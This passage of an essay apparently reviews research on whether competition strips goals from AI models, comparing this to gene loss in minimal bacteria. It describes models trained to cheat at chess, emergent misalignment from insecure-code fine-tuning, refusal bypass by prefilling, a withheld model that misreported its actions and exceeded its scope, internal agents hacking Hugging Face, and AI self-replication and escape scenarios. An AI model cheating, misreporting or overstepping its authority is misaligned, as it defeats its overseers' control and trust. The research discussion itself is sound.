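Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that much of this pattern came from training every adapter with the same step size. They chose the best step size for each rank and trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that had been told to love cats. A student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also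 transferred the preference strongly.

Feng and colleagues suggest that taking on the preference is a simple way for a student to fit the teacher's numbers. A student with many adjustable weights and few examples can memorise the examples instead, but this is harder with fewer weights or more examples.

Another of Nief and colleagues' findings still stands. A student's preference for wolves showed up in 50% of answers when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training, but in 13% when the experimenters left them out. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 9%. Feng and colleagues used the same instructions in training and testing, so their results don't show whether the trait would persist in other settings.

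A shared starting point probably matters because the same change to the weights has the same side effects in both models. The clearest example comes from networks much simpler than language models. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) reports that a student trained on pure noise can still inherit its teacher's ability to recognise handwritten digits, provided both networks began with the same random weights. In language models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to a single steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the network's internal activity.

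If only a single vector passes, complicated goals might not transfer. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the standard method transferred simple preferences in only one of four models tested, and failed to transfer the opinion that AI is superior to humans. But Dubiński and colleagues transferred more complex traits by changing the method. In one experiment, they trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions. A student model trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while the teacher scored 95.2%.

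In another experiment, the teacher played chess against a program that it could beat only by tampering with the game. The researchers altered the teacher's internal activity so that it tried to cheat every time, then had it produce 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on these sequences and on the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. Training on numbers from an unaltered teacher did not raise the rate.

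A tendency to cheat at chess is closer to a goal than a favourite animal is, though none of these experiments tested a final goal. If goals do pass in this way, a lean variant could regain a lost goal by training on data from relatives that still have it. This would have the same effect on the population as designers repeatedly restoring the goal, even if no designer intended it.

Distillation also brings back the loss of fidelity that exact copying removes. In the experiments with letters and chess, the student acquired roughly half of the difference between the untrained model and the teacher. If each of five successive students acquired half of its teacher's difference from the untrained model, the last would keep about 3% of the original difference. The experiments did not test such a chain, and the proportion would surely vary with the trait and the training method. But a goal that survives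 any number of exact copies could fade quickly through repeated distillation, even without selection against it.

### Two million models

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has the largest public record of which models derive from which. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected the records of all 1.86 million models on the site and used them to draw family trees. When developers upload a model, they can name the one they started from and say whether they fine-tuned it, compressed it, merged it with others or added an adapter. Each such statement gives one link in a tree. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts about 3 million links in the data.

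One family of 147 models on Hugging Face descends from a language model made by IBM. The original has 18 children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest compressed. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own, but the family still reaches five generations. Some other families on the site reach nearly 40. Merges are much rarer than the other kinds of descent, so most lineages on the site are asexual or nearly so.

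Laufer and colleagues compared related models by treating each model's public description, which lists details such as its task, languages and licence, as its DNA. They scored two models as more similar when their descriptions shared more terms, and gave rarer terms more weight. Members of a family were much more alike than models picked at random, and close relatives were generally more alike than distant ones.

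Siblings, however, resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. If each child independently changes a random tenth of its parent's traits, it still shares 90% with the parent, but two siblings share only about 81% with each other. The siblings must therefore have changed in the same direction, and the researchers found this when they looked at single traits.

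- **Licences** changed in about 15% of cases, usually from restrictive or commercial terms to more permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's licence.
- **Languages** became fewer, and the change was overwhelmingly towards English.
- **Documentation** shrank to about half the parent's length on average, and about 30% of derived models had text that described itself as automatically generated.
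- **Tasks** changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes fitted a single order, broadly from basic processing of text or sound towards generating and classifying content.

Documentation and restrictive licence terms were lost because people fine-tuning a model chose a new licence or let their software write the description. The loss looks rather like streamlining, since documentation and restrictive terms are both a nuisance to someone who wants to reuse a model. But these comparisons are between parent models and their own children, so they measure the transmission term in Price's equation and don't show that models with short documentation or permissive licences leave more descendants.

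The descriptions also give little idea of what is in the weights. A model whose page lists only English may still answer in French, and a change of licence doesn't change its goals. The study is good evidence that developers change whole families of models in the same direction, but it doesn't show whether they remove goals. Even the longest of these lineages would give selection alone little time to remove them. Over 40 generations, a variant would need an advantage of about 35% per generation to grow from one in a million to half the population.

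## Whether a goal can be lost while capabilities stay

Exact copying lets a model's copies inherit the loss of a goal, but premise 3 also requires that the model can lose the goal and keep its capabilities. A genome cannot always lose one function and keep the rest, because many genes affect several traits and a cell may be able to lose either of two genes but not both. One team of biologists found out how far this limits gene loss by trying to remove every gene a bacterium could live without.

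### The smallest working genome

*Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues, 2016) describes work on *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects cattle and goats. The team had already built a strain called JCVI-syn1.0, whose synthetic copy of the genome has 901 genes. They cut this down to the fewest genes that would still let the cell grow at a workable rate in a rich laboratory medium.

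Their first design relied on what biochemists knew and on limited data about which genes the cell could survive without. It left out 440 genes. They divided the design into eight segments and tested each one in an otherwise complete genome. Only one segment gave living colonies, and those grew poorly.

To get better data, the team broke genes at random by inserting transposons. They checked which broken genes appeared in living cells soon after the insertion, and again after more than 40 generations. Cells grew well without any one of 432 genes, and 240 were essential. The other 229 were "quasi-essential", meaning that cells without one of them survived at first but grew more slowly and were gradually displaced by faster-growing cells. The first design had treated some of these genes as dispensable because it relied on early data that came only from the first check.

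In the next design, each of the eight segments worked in an otherwise complete genome, but a cell with all eight did not live. This can happen when two genes supply the same vital function, because a cell can lose either one without harm but dies if it loses both. Biologists call two such genes a synthetic lethal pair. The 432 genes form 93,096 possible pairs, too many to test one at a time, so the team looked for genes that had become necessary in a partly reduced genome and found 26 candidates to put back.

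The result, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes, 428 fewer than the strain it came from. It doubles in about 180 minutes instead of 60 and grows in irregular shapes. Breuer, Earnest and colleagues (2019) report in *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* that a version with 19 of the genes put back forms normal round cells and doubles in about two hours. The team that built JCVI-syn3.0 could not assign a specific function to 149 of its 473 genes. According to the later article *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, the function of about 15% of the genes is still unknown.

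Much of the genome did prove separable. In a parallel effort, Hutchison and colleagues deleted 255 genes in steps, removing a third of the DNA, and the resulting strain grew at about the same rate as the original. The review *Bacterial genome reductions* describes one *E. coli* strain that lost 6.8% of its genome with no improvement in growth, and another that lost 29.7% and took almost twice as long to double. A cell can lose many genes with little effect, but the damage increases as more are deleted.

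### Two thousand generations later

A damaged cell can also recover. In *Evolution of a minimal cell* (2023), Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues studied a close relative of JCVI-syn3.0 that has 493 genes. In direct competition, its fitness was 53% lower than the 901-gene strain's. They then grew four populations of each strain for 2,000 generations, over 300 days. By the end, the minimal cells had an average fitness of 0.998, where 1 is the 901-gene strain's fitness at the start. The 901-gene strain had also improved, so the minimal cells had not caught up with its descendants.

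The minimal cells could not get their lost genes back, but they recovered through mutations in the genes they still had. The mutated genes were partly different from those that changed in the larger genome. One gene that changed in both, *ftsZ*, helps control cell division and shape. The effect of changing it depended on which other genes were present, as a mutation that cut its protein short raised fitness by 25% in the larger genome but by only 14% in the minimal one.

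If AI models behave similarly, a developer who damages a model by removing a goal may be able to train it back to its former level. Premise 3 would then not require a removal that does no damage. But the damaged variant has to last long enough to recover. In open competition, a cell half as fit as its rivals would disappear well before 2,000 generations had passed. The minimal cells survived because the researchers grew them separately, and AI developers can likewise keep a damaged model out of competition while they repair it.

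### The orthogonality thesis

Discussions of whether an AI's goals and capabilities can vary independently usually start from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. An extremely intelligent system could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular beach.

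Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a very complicated goal. An agent may also need to connect a goal to its decision-making before it really has that goal, which takes processing power. An intelligent agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about which agents are possible. It does not imply that anyone can delete a goal from a particular network and leave everything else unchanged. Similarly, a house can be designed without a particular wall, but knocking that wall out of a finished house may bring down the roof. Bostrom makes a related point in a footnote, where he writes that the thesis does not mean that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal is easy in practice.

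The same paper contains a small version of the argument from streamlining. Bostrom generally expects agents to protect their final goals, but he lists storage costs among the reasons an agent might change them. If part of a goal takes a lot of storage or processing and is unlikely to affect a decision, the agent has a reason to discard that part. To do this, the agent would have to find the part and remove it without damaging the rest of itself. It would also gain little, since a goal in the weights probably takes up very little capacity.

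### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that agents do not divide neatly into intelligence and goals. Taylor starts from two versions of orthogonality that Yudkowsky distinguished. The weak version holds that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong version adds that building such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Taylor takes the strong version to imply roughly this about the length of the code an agent needs:

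length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

If a neural network's goals were fully independent of its intelligence, removing a goal would leave its capabilities intact. Taylor thinks this strong version of the orthogonality thesis is false, but also rejects the opposite view, that all agents converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent. Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that some parts of an agent are neither independent of its intelligence nor fully determined by it.

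Taylor argues that an agent has to express its goals in terms of what it thinks exists. As the agent learns more, it revises those ideas, and what an old goal refers to may then be unclear. A person who cares about free will and then studies physics can run into this problem. Taylor also argues that thinking reveals inconsistencies in people's values, and that people often change their values to remove them.

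Taylor also shows that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of rain is 1/3, and carrying an umbrella is worth 6 to the agent if it rains and −2 if it stays dry. On average, carrying the umbrella is worth 1/3 × 6 − 2/3 × 2 = 2/3, so the agent carries it. A second agent thinks the chance of rain is 1/2, but everything that happens in the rain matters half as much to it. Carrying the umbrella is worth 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 2 = 1/2 to this agent, which is three quarters of the first agent's figure. The same factor applies to every other choice, so the two agents always act alike. Someone who trains a network only on its choices can't be sure whether they are changing its values or its beliefs, and a change to its beliefs could make its predictions worse.

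These arguments cast real doubt on the strong version of orthogonality, though most of them concern how goals change as an agent becomes more intelligent, not what happens when someone removes a goal from a finished network. Taylor adds that a goal takes less code to specify if it reuses parts the mind already has, but that wouldn't by itself make the goal hard to remove. If a goal to prevent injuries relies on a model's medical knowledge, the model could lose the goal and keep the knowledge. Removing a goal does damage when a capability depends on it, for example if a model checks its code carefully only because it cares about the people who will use it.

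*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* extends Taylor's view into an argument about competition. It argues that a brilliant agent devoted to making paperclips is possible, but that it would have to work out again what counts as a paperclip each time its understanding of the world changed, and might lose to rivals that value intelligence for its own sake. The essay doesn't estimate how much effort this would take. An agent could also put off the question while it competed, much as the probes in Shulman's example put off creating happy lives.

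### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning tests entanglement more directly, because researchers can train a network on something narrow and see what else changes. Betley and colleagues found the best-known case by accident. They fine-tuned a model on examples in which a user made an ordinary request for code and received code with hidden security flaws. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, while models trained on matched control data did not. This spread from narrow training to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment.

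Later experiments often use bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical test. The researchers ask the fine-tuned model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

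In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%, although the fine-tuning was not intended to make it less honest.

Removing a behaviour can have similar side effects. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that training a model to stop refusing certain requests could make it misaligned more broadly. This is closer to losing a goal than training on bad code is, since a refusal is the sort of restriction that competition might penalise. Broad misalignment can also pass from one model to another. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a student model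 can become misaligned by training on number sequences from a teacher model that had learned to write insecure code, even when numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, are removed.

Narrow training might have changed only the narrow behaviour if the researchers had done it differently. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They tested only one narrow task, so their result doesn't rule out other methods.

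The spread does have limits. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, set out to predict which questions would draw harmful answers. They collected 822 real users' prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on each prompt and measured how far it was from the average for the training examples. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score its answers for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. In the models before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07. So a prompt that the model already processed much like the training examples tended to draw a worse answer afterwards. (These figures use whichever layer of each network gave the best correlation, though many other layers showed the same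 pattern.)

The form of the training data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code that gave the same wrong answers, and made similar changes to other data. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%, even though the content was the same. They separately prompted a model to play an evil persona, and its answers did not get milder with distance from the training data. They take this difference as evidence against the popular idea that fine-tuning makes the model switch to such a persona.

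Rao and colleagues found that apparent recovery could depend on answer length, which is equally superficial. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to make it behave well, and it seemed to stay that way through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again.

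These results show that a model's values are partly tied to one another. They are much weaker evidence on whether values are tied to capabilities, because the usual test counts only coherent answers and doesn't measure how well the model does difficult work. A model may be able to become broadly misaligned and remain just as capable.

In the argument from streamlining, this kind of entanglement could make the loss of goals more likely. If competition favours models that will help with slightly dishonest marketing, a developer might train away the scruple against it. If other scruples weaken as a side effect, the model loses goals that were no handicap. A synthetic lethal pair protects a gene because a cell that loses both genes dies, but values that only support one another lack this protection.

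### Directions and neurons

Other evidence suggests that researchers can sometimes locate a trait in a network and change it with little effect on the rest. As a network processes text, its internal activity at each point is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers can record the average activity when the model has instructions to be evil and subtract the average when it has instructions to be kind. The difference is a direction, v, that roughly represents the trait. If v has a length of 1, they can remove the trait's component from any activity h by calculating

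h′ = h − (h·v)v

where h·v measures how far h points along v. This leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Adding or subtracting a multiple of v, which researchers call steering, strengthens or weakens the trait. Copies of the model's weights do not inherit steering that someone applies while the model runs, but a developer can build the removal of a direction into the weights, and copies will then inherit that.

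In the Llama experiment, the researchers took an honesty direction from the original model and used it to steer the misaligned one. Two versions of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, above the original 56.3%, and cut the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%. The direction still worked after fine-tuning, so that part of the network's organisation had survived. But steering removed only about half of the misalignment, so the rest must have had other sources.

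Directions also differ more between models than early results suggested. Researchers had reported that models misaligned by different data share nearly the same misalignment direction. Li and colleagues compared such directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the model Olmo, training on medical advice and training on financial advice produced directions with a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned, while removing its own direction made it less misaligned. A developer who wants to delete a trait can't assume that a direction found in one model will work in another, even if both started from the same weights.

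Neurons, the smallest working parts of a network, may be more orderly than researchers used to think. Most researchers thought a single neuron usually responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts, so they trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could trace a model's computations through about as few neurons as autoencoder features.

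This should make it easier to find the parts of a network that contribute to a goal, but a developer may not be able to remove them safely. The gene *ftsZ* encodes a single protein with a fairly well understood job, yet changing it affects how a cell divides, what shape it takes and how fast it grows. A neuron that responds only to descriptions of injured people could likewise help a model both to give first aid advice and to avoid hurting anyone. Deleting the neuron would damage both. If the neuron affects the model's choices through a separate connection, weakening that connection might damage only the avoidance of harm.

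### The capability cost of alignment

Developers usually add much of a model's character late, by fine-tuning a network that has already acquired most of its knowledge from an enormous body of text. Researchers call any capability lost in this process the alignment tax. A large loss would show that values and capabilities interfere with each other, and would give models without those values an advantage.

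Rao and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training competed with preserving capabilities. They also review evidence that this training is shallow. In one study, it mainly affected the first few tokens of an answer, which helps to explain why people can bypass a model's refusals by writing the start of the answer themselves. If a model's values are a thin layer on top of its capabilities, losing the values should do the capabilities little harm, as premise 3 requires.

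The same review also reports that aligned models tend to drift back towards the behaviour they learned from their original training data, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models trained on more data. This resembles deletion bias in bacteria. Repeated fine-tuning for other purposes could erode a model's values even if those values did not make it less competitive.

The net loss in performance from alignment in current models is hard to state as a single number, because the same training often teaches a model to follow instructions and answer in a useful form. A network that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so alignment training as a whole probably helps a model compete, even if some parts of it do not.

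Measuring how much capability a model lost when it was trained to have a goal would not show how much it could gain by losing the goal. If fine-tuning overwrote some of the model's knowledge of chemistry, deleting the goal afterwards would not restore that knowledge. The developer would have to return to the file saved before the fine-tuning and repeat the useful parts of the training without the goal. That is often possible, but it means building a new model, which is quite unlike a bacterium losing a gene.

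### Useful goals and idle ones

A goal can help a model compete by making it more useful. If a coding model aims to produce working programs as an end in itself, removing that aim would make it worse at the job people choose it for. Premise 1 covers only goals that do not help an agent compete, so the argument from streamlining predicts that this one would survive. The table gives other cases.

| Goal | Effect in competition | Likely result of removing it |
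|---|---|---|
| Write programs that work | Helps | Worse programs |
| Tell customers the truth | Helps if customers can check, and may hurt if they can't | More sales at first, perhaps less trust later |
| Never assist fraud | Loses some jobs and may attract cautious clients | More jobs, and perhaps wider misconduct |
| Protect a rare moth | Almost none in most jobs | Almost none, unless the training has side effects |

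The goal about the moth is the closest match to a surplus gene, but competition would put more pressure on the refusal to help with fraud. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that removing that refusal could also have the widest side effects.

Whether a goal is idle also depends on the environment. JCVI-syn3.0 kept all 15 genes that Hutchison and colleagues classed under glucose transport and breakdown, but only 2 of the 36 for using other sources of carbon. This was because the laboratory supplied glucose. In a different medium, the lost genes might have been essential. Similarly, a model's honesty could look useless in a market where nobody checks its answers and become valuable when people begin to check.

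### Whether present systems have goals to lose

Some critics think AI systems lack the kind of goals this discussion assumes. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes two meanings of the word "goal". He argues that evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations and are tied to a sense of self and an impulse to survive, whereas AI systems have narrow targets that depend on context, and do nothing unless prompted. Boudry accepts that natural selection in the wild could eventually produce AI systems with drives of their own, but doesn't think intelligence alone would.

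Drexler reaches a similar view in *The Resource Frame*. Training rewards a model for doing tasks well, not for surviving. Many applications also combine dozens of models that each run briefly for a task, so no single lasting entity exists to hold a goal. Drexler accepts that language models can act as if they wanted to survive, because they learn from text written by people who do. But this behavior is a learned pattern that appears only in some contexts, and developers can change it more easily than a drive on which everything else depends.

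If Boudry and Drexler are right, there is less in a model for the comparison with genomes to apply to. A bacterium's gene is there whether or not the cell is using it, but a model's "goal" may be only a tendency to behave a certain way in a certain role. Developers could often remove such a goal by changing the role. Still, a tendency to refuse fraudulent work affects which jobs a model gets, whether or not it is part of a unified self. Competition could act on that tendency, and people would have reason to care about losing it. Boudry also quotes a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that developers talk about AI systems' motivations because this helps predict how the systems will behave.

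The objection may also apply less to future systems. One reader replied to Boudry that the length of the tasks agents can complete has been doubling about every seven months, and that agents with a coherent identity and lasting goals will probably follow soon. Longer tasks do not strictly require such agents, because, as Drexler points out, a system can keep its knowledge and skills from one task to the next without any drive to preserve itself. But Drexler also lists ways lasting goals could arise, including reinforcement learning through long interaction with an environment, designs that deliberately maintain a goal, and companies that use AI systems to maximise profit.

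How easily such goals could be separated from capabilities probably depends on where they are stored. An agent that works for weeks might keep its goals in a file of notes, and someone could then delete one without affecting the agent's skills. If training instead teaches the network to keep pursuing a goal despite distractions and setbacks, the goal and the ability to finish long tasks could develop together. Removing the goal might then make the agent less persistent at everything else, so a developer who needs that persistence would have a reason to keep the goal.

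## Who decides which AI systems are copied

Premise 4 is that leaner variants leave more copies because they are leaner. This is true of bacteria such as *Pelagibacter*. A cell that needs less phosphorus to divide can divide where a larger cell can't, so it leaves more descendants without anyone having to prefer it. A cheap AI model, however, spreads only when a person, or software that a person has set up, copies its weights to more machines, and that person may care about price, skill, safety, national security or a pleasant manner.

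Whether premise 4 is true therefore depends on what the people who copy models want and how much they can find out about the models. The most developed debate on this is about whether AI systems will become selfish, not whether they will lose unhelpful goals, but most of its arguments apply to both questions.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich respond to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. They accept that AI systems vary, inherit traits and differ in success, which is all a minimal definition of natural selection requires. But dogs meet those conditions too, and most dogs are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding.

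Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam freely and choose their own mates. By this standard, Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated. Some systems improve themselves or use evolutionary search, but people still decide which ones to launch, change or abandon. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

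A domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. The result depends on what the breeder wants, and a breeder may want a trait that only burdens the animal. A modern dairy cow makes far more milk than her calf could drink. This would be a ruinous waste in the wild, but it persists because farmers want the milk. Developers could keep a burdensome goal in their models for a similar reason.

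Developers could also remove a goal that does not make the model less efficient. In *The Selfish Machine*, an essay for general readers, Boudry (2025) recommends that AI systems never resist being switched off or reprogrammed and have no trace of a self-preservation instinct. A developer might go further and want a model with no aims beyond its instructions. That developer would have a reason to train away a concern for rare moths, even if that concern had never slowed the model down. Premise 4 would then be false, but the goal would still disappear.

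Boudry and Friederich do not think competition between companies changes this picture much, because companies compete to please customers. Their example is aviation, where airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Safety standards for nuclear power also became stricter over the decades, although critics had expected competition to erode them.

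The two philosophers add that this works only if customers, regulators or courts penalize dangerous systems. They also discuss two reasons AI may be harder to regulate: it has so many uses that nobody can list every way it might fail, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. They answer the second by saying that breeders also worked without understanding genes, and sometimes had accidents, such as poisonous potato varieties.

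Many of the goals people would most like AI systems to keep protect someone other than the customer. A model that refuses to help with fraud, for example, protects the victims, who have no say in which model the fraudster uses. Airline passengers, by contrast, have every reason to care about safety, because they die in the crash if the airline neglects it. Nuclear power is a closer precedent, since an accident harms people whether or not they buy the electricity. Boudry's essay attributes nuclear power's safety mainly to public fear of radiation, and describes the regulation that followed as draconian. If that is right, political pressure protected outsiders more than the market did.

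### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more worried view in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They discuss "evolvable AI", systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish two settings. In a **breeder setting**, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an **ecosystem setting**, replicators copy themselves and the environment alone determines which persist.

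One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. A program that needs less of either has a direct advantage, so premise 4 can be true in Tierra much as it is in the sea. But researchers run Tierra in a sealed environment. It is evidence of what can happen when people stop choosing which programs are copied, but it doesn't show that AI developers have stopped choosing which systems to copy.

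The two settings correspond closely to what Boudry and Friederich call domestication and going feral, so both sides agree that it matters who controls reproduction. They disagree about how close AI is to escaping that control. Müller and colleagues think some current methods, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving slowly towards an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which answers the PNAS paper's objections one at a time, Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks that determine which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have offspring. He is right about that example. His essay also appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and PNAS published a condensed version as a letter in July.

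Müller and colleagues object first that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions succeed. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry answers that domestication was rarely centralised. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds, often without a plan, and because they wanted different things, dogs evolved in many directions. Having many people select AI systems for different purposes should likewise make it less likely that all the systems evolve towards one selfish type.

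Tastes differ on some traits of AI systems, but nearly everyone prefers a lower bill. Independent developers can also push models in the same direction without coordinating. When Laufer and colleagues studied families of models on Hugging Face, they found that models derived from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent, because developers had made similar changes. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for something similar, in which people keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed without meaning to. If most companies choose the cheapest model that meets their needs, they could make AI systems leaner in the same way.

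The PNAS paper's next objection is that selection continues after release. A company may choose docile models, but a social media platform may then favour whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals may favour whatever gets past filters. Boudry accepts this but says that such models still have breeders, even if the breeders have bad intentions. Blind evolution isn't needed to explain addictive cigarettes, because tobacco companies designed them. He is right about the explanation, but deliberate selection can also cause a model to lose its goals. If a platform fine-tunes a model to hold people's attention and weakens its honesty in the process, the loss is the same as it would be under blind selection.

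The strongest objection is that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the ability that has let people control other species. Farmers have selected for traits such as fur colour, the taste of milk and the size of corn stalks, none of which helps an animal or plant escape. A diagram in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, shows control staying intact as the selected trait improves in animals but eroding as it improves in AI.

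Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. They are now far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control, which shows that ability alone doesn't produce a wish to escape. But a chess program can only move pieces on a board, while customers want AI agents that can use a computer, search for information and work around obstacles. An agent like that could exceed its instructions because it pursues its task too hard, even if it doesn't want power or survival.

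Both sides agree that if AI systems went feral, any imperfect attempt to eradicate them would favour the ones best at evading it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The institute's announcement therefore calls for complete, centralised human control of AI reproduction. Boudry expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe.

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle in *Reply to Boudry*. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also pointed to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without human help. They wrote that this is not yet evolution but could allow a shift to an ecosystem setting. Boudry responded that the principle tends to ignore the harm of going without a technology.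 Opposition to nuclear power, for instance, led to deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Neither side says how to tell when a system has passed from one setting to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a further letter to PNAS, suggest assessing five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
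- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- whether anything, such as fine-tuning or self-modification, produces variation
- what rewards, benchmarks or market pressures act on the variants
- what access it has to browsers, cloud computers, robots and the like

A company's coding agent could easily have most of these. It might rewrite its own instructions, save them for later sessions and lose out to another version if users rate it badly. But if only an engineer can start new copies, the engineer can still keep a version that is slower or more expensive than the others. Rana and Singh also recommend that developers record the descent of prompts, memories and adapters as well as models, so that auditors can trace where a trait came from.

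### Models that people held back, withdrew and adopted

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which might well have helped it compete. The model was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint published as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. But it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which check whether a model does what people intend, and it was less honest about which actions it had taken. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

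NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay, while Mint reports that OpenAI would turn to improving later models. Either way, the decision is close to a direct counterexample to premise 4. A tendency to ask for permission slows an agent down. GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to ask and got more done, but OpenAI declined to distribute it. The case also fits Boudry's claim that AI companies select against deception when they find it.

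It also gives some support to Müller and colleagues. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal of a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and avoiding "laziness". In Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, she says the new model improved on laziness but fell short on staying within scope and reporting its work. That is what one would expect if useful persistence makes models harder to control, though a single model can't establish that it generally does.

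A model can also gain copies without a public release. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test. Mint notes that many known incidents of this kind involved models that OpenAI never planned to release. A model that no customer would accept can therefore still run in large numbers inside the company that made it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that this slows its releases.

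OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said this put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards, and it has proposed shared ones so that careful companies don't fall behind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on models in August, only days after Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Anthropic later delayed the start of training for new models by six weeks. Bostrom's point about countries applies to companies here, because if one company rejects profitable models and another accepts them, selection can act on the companies themselves.

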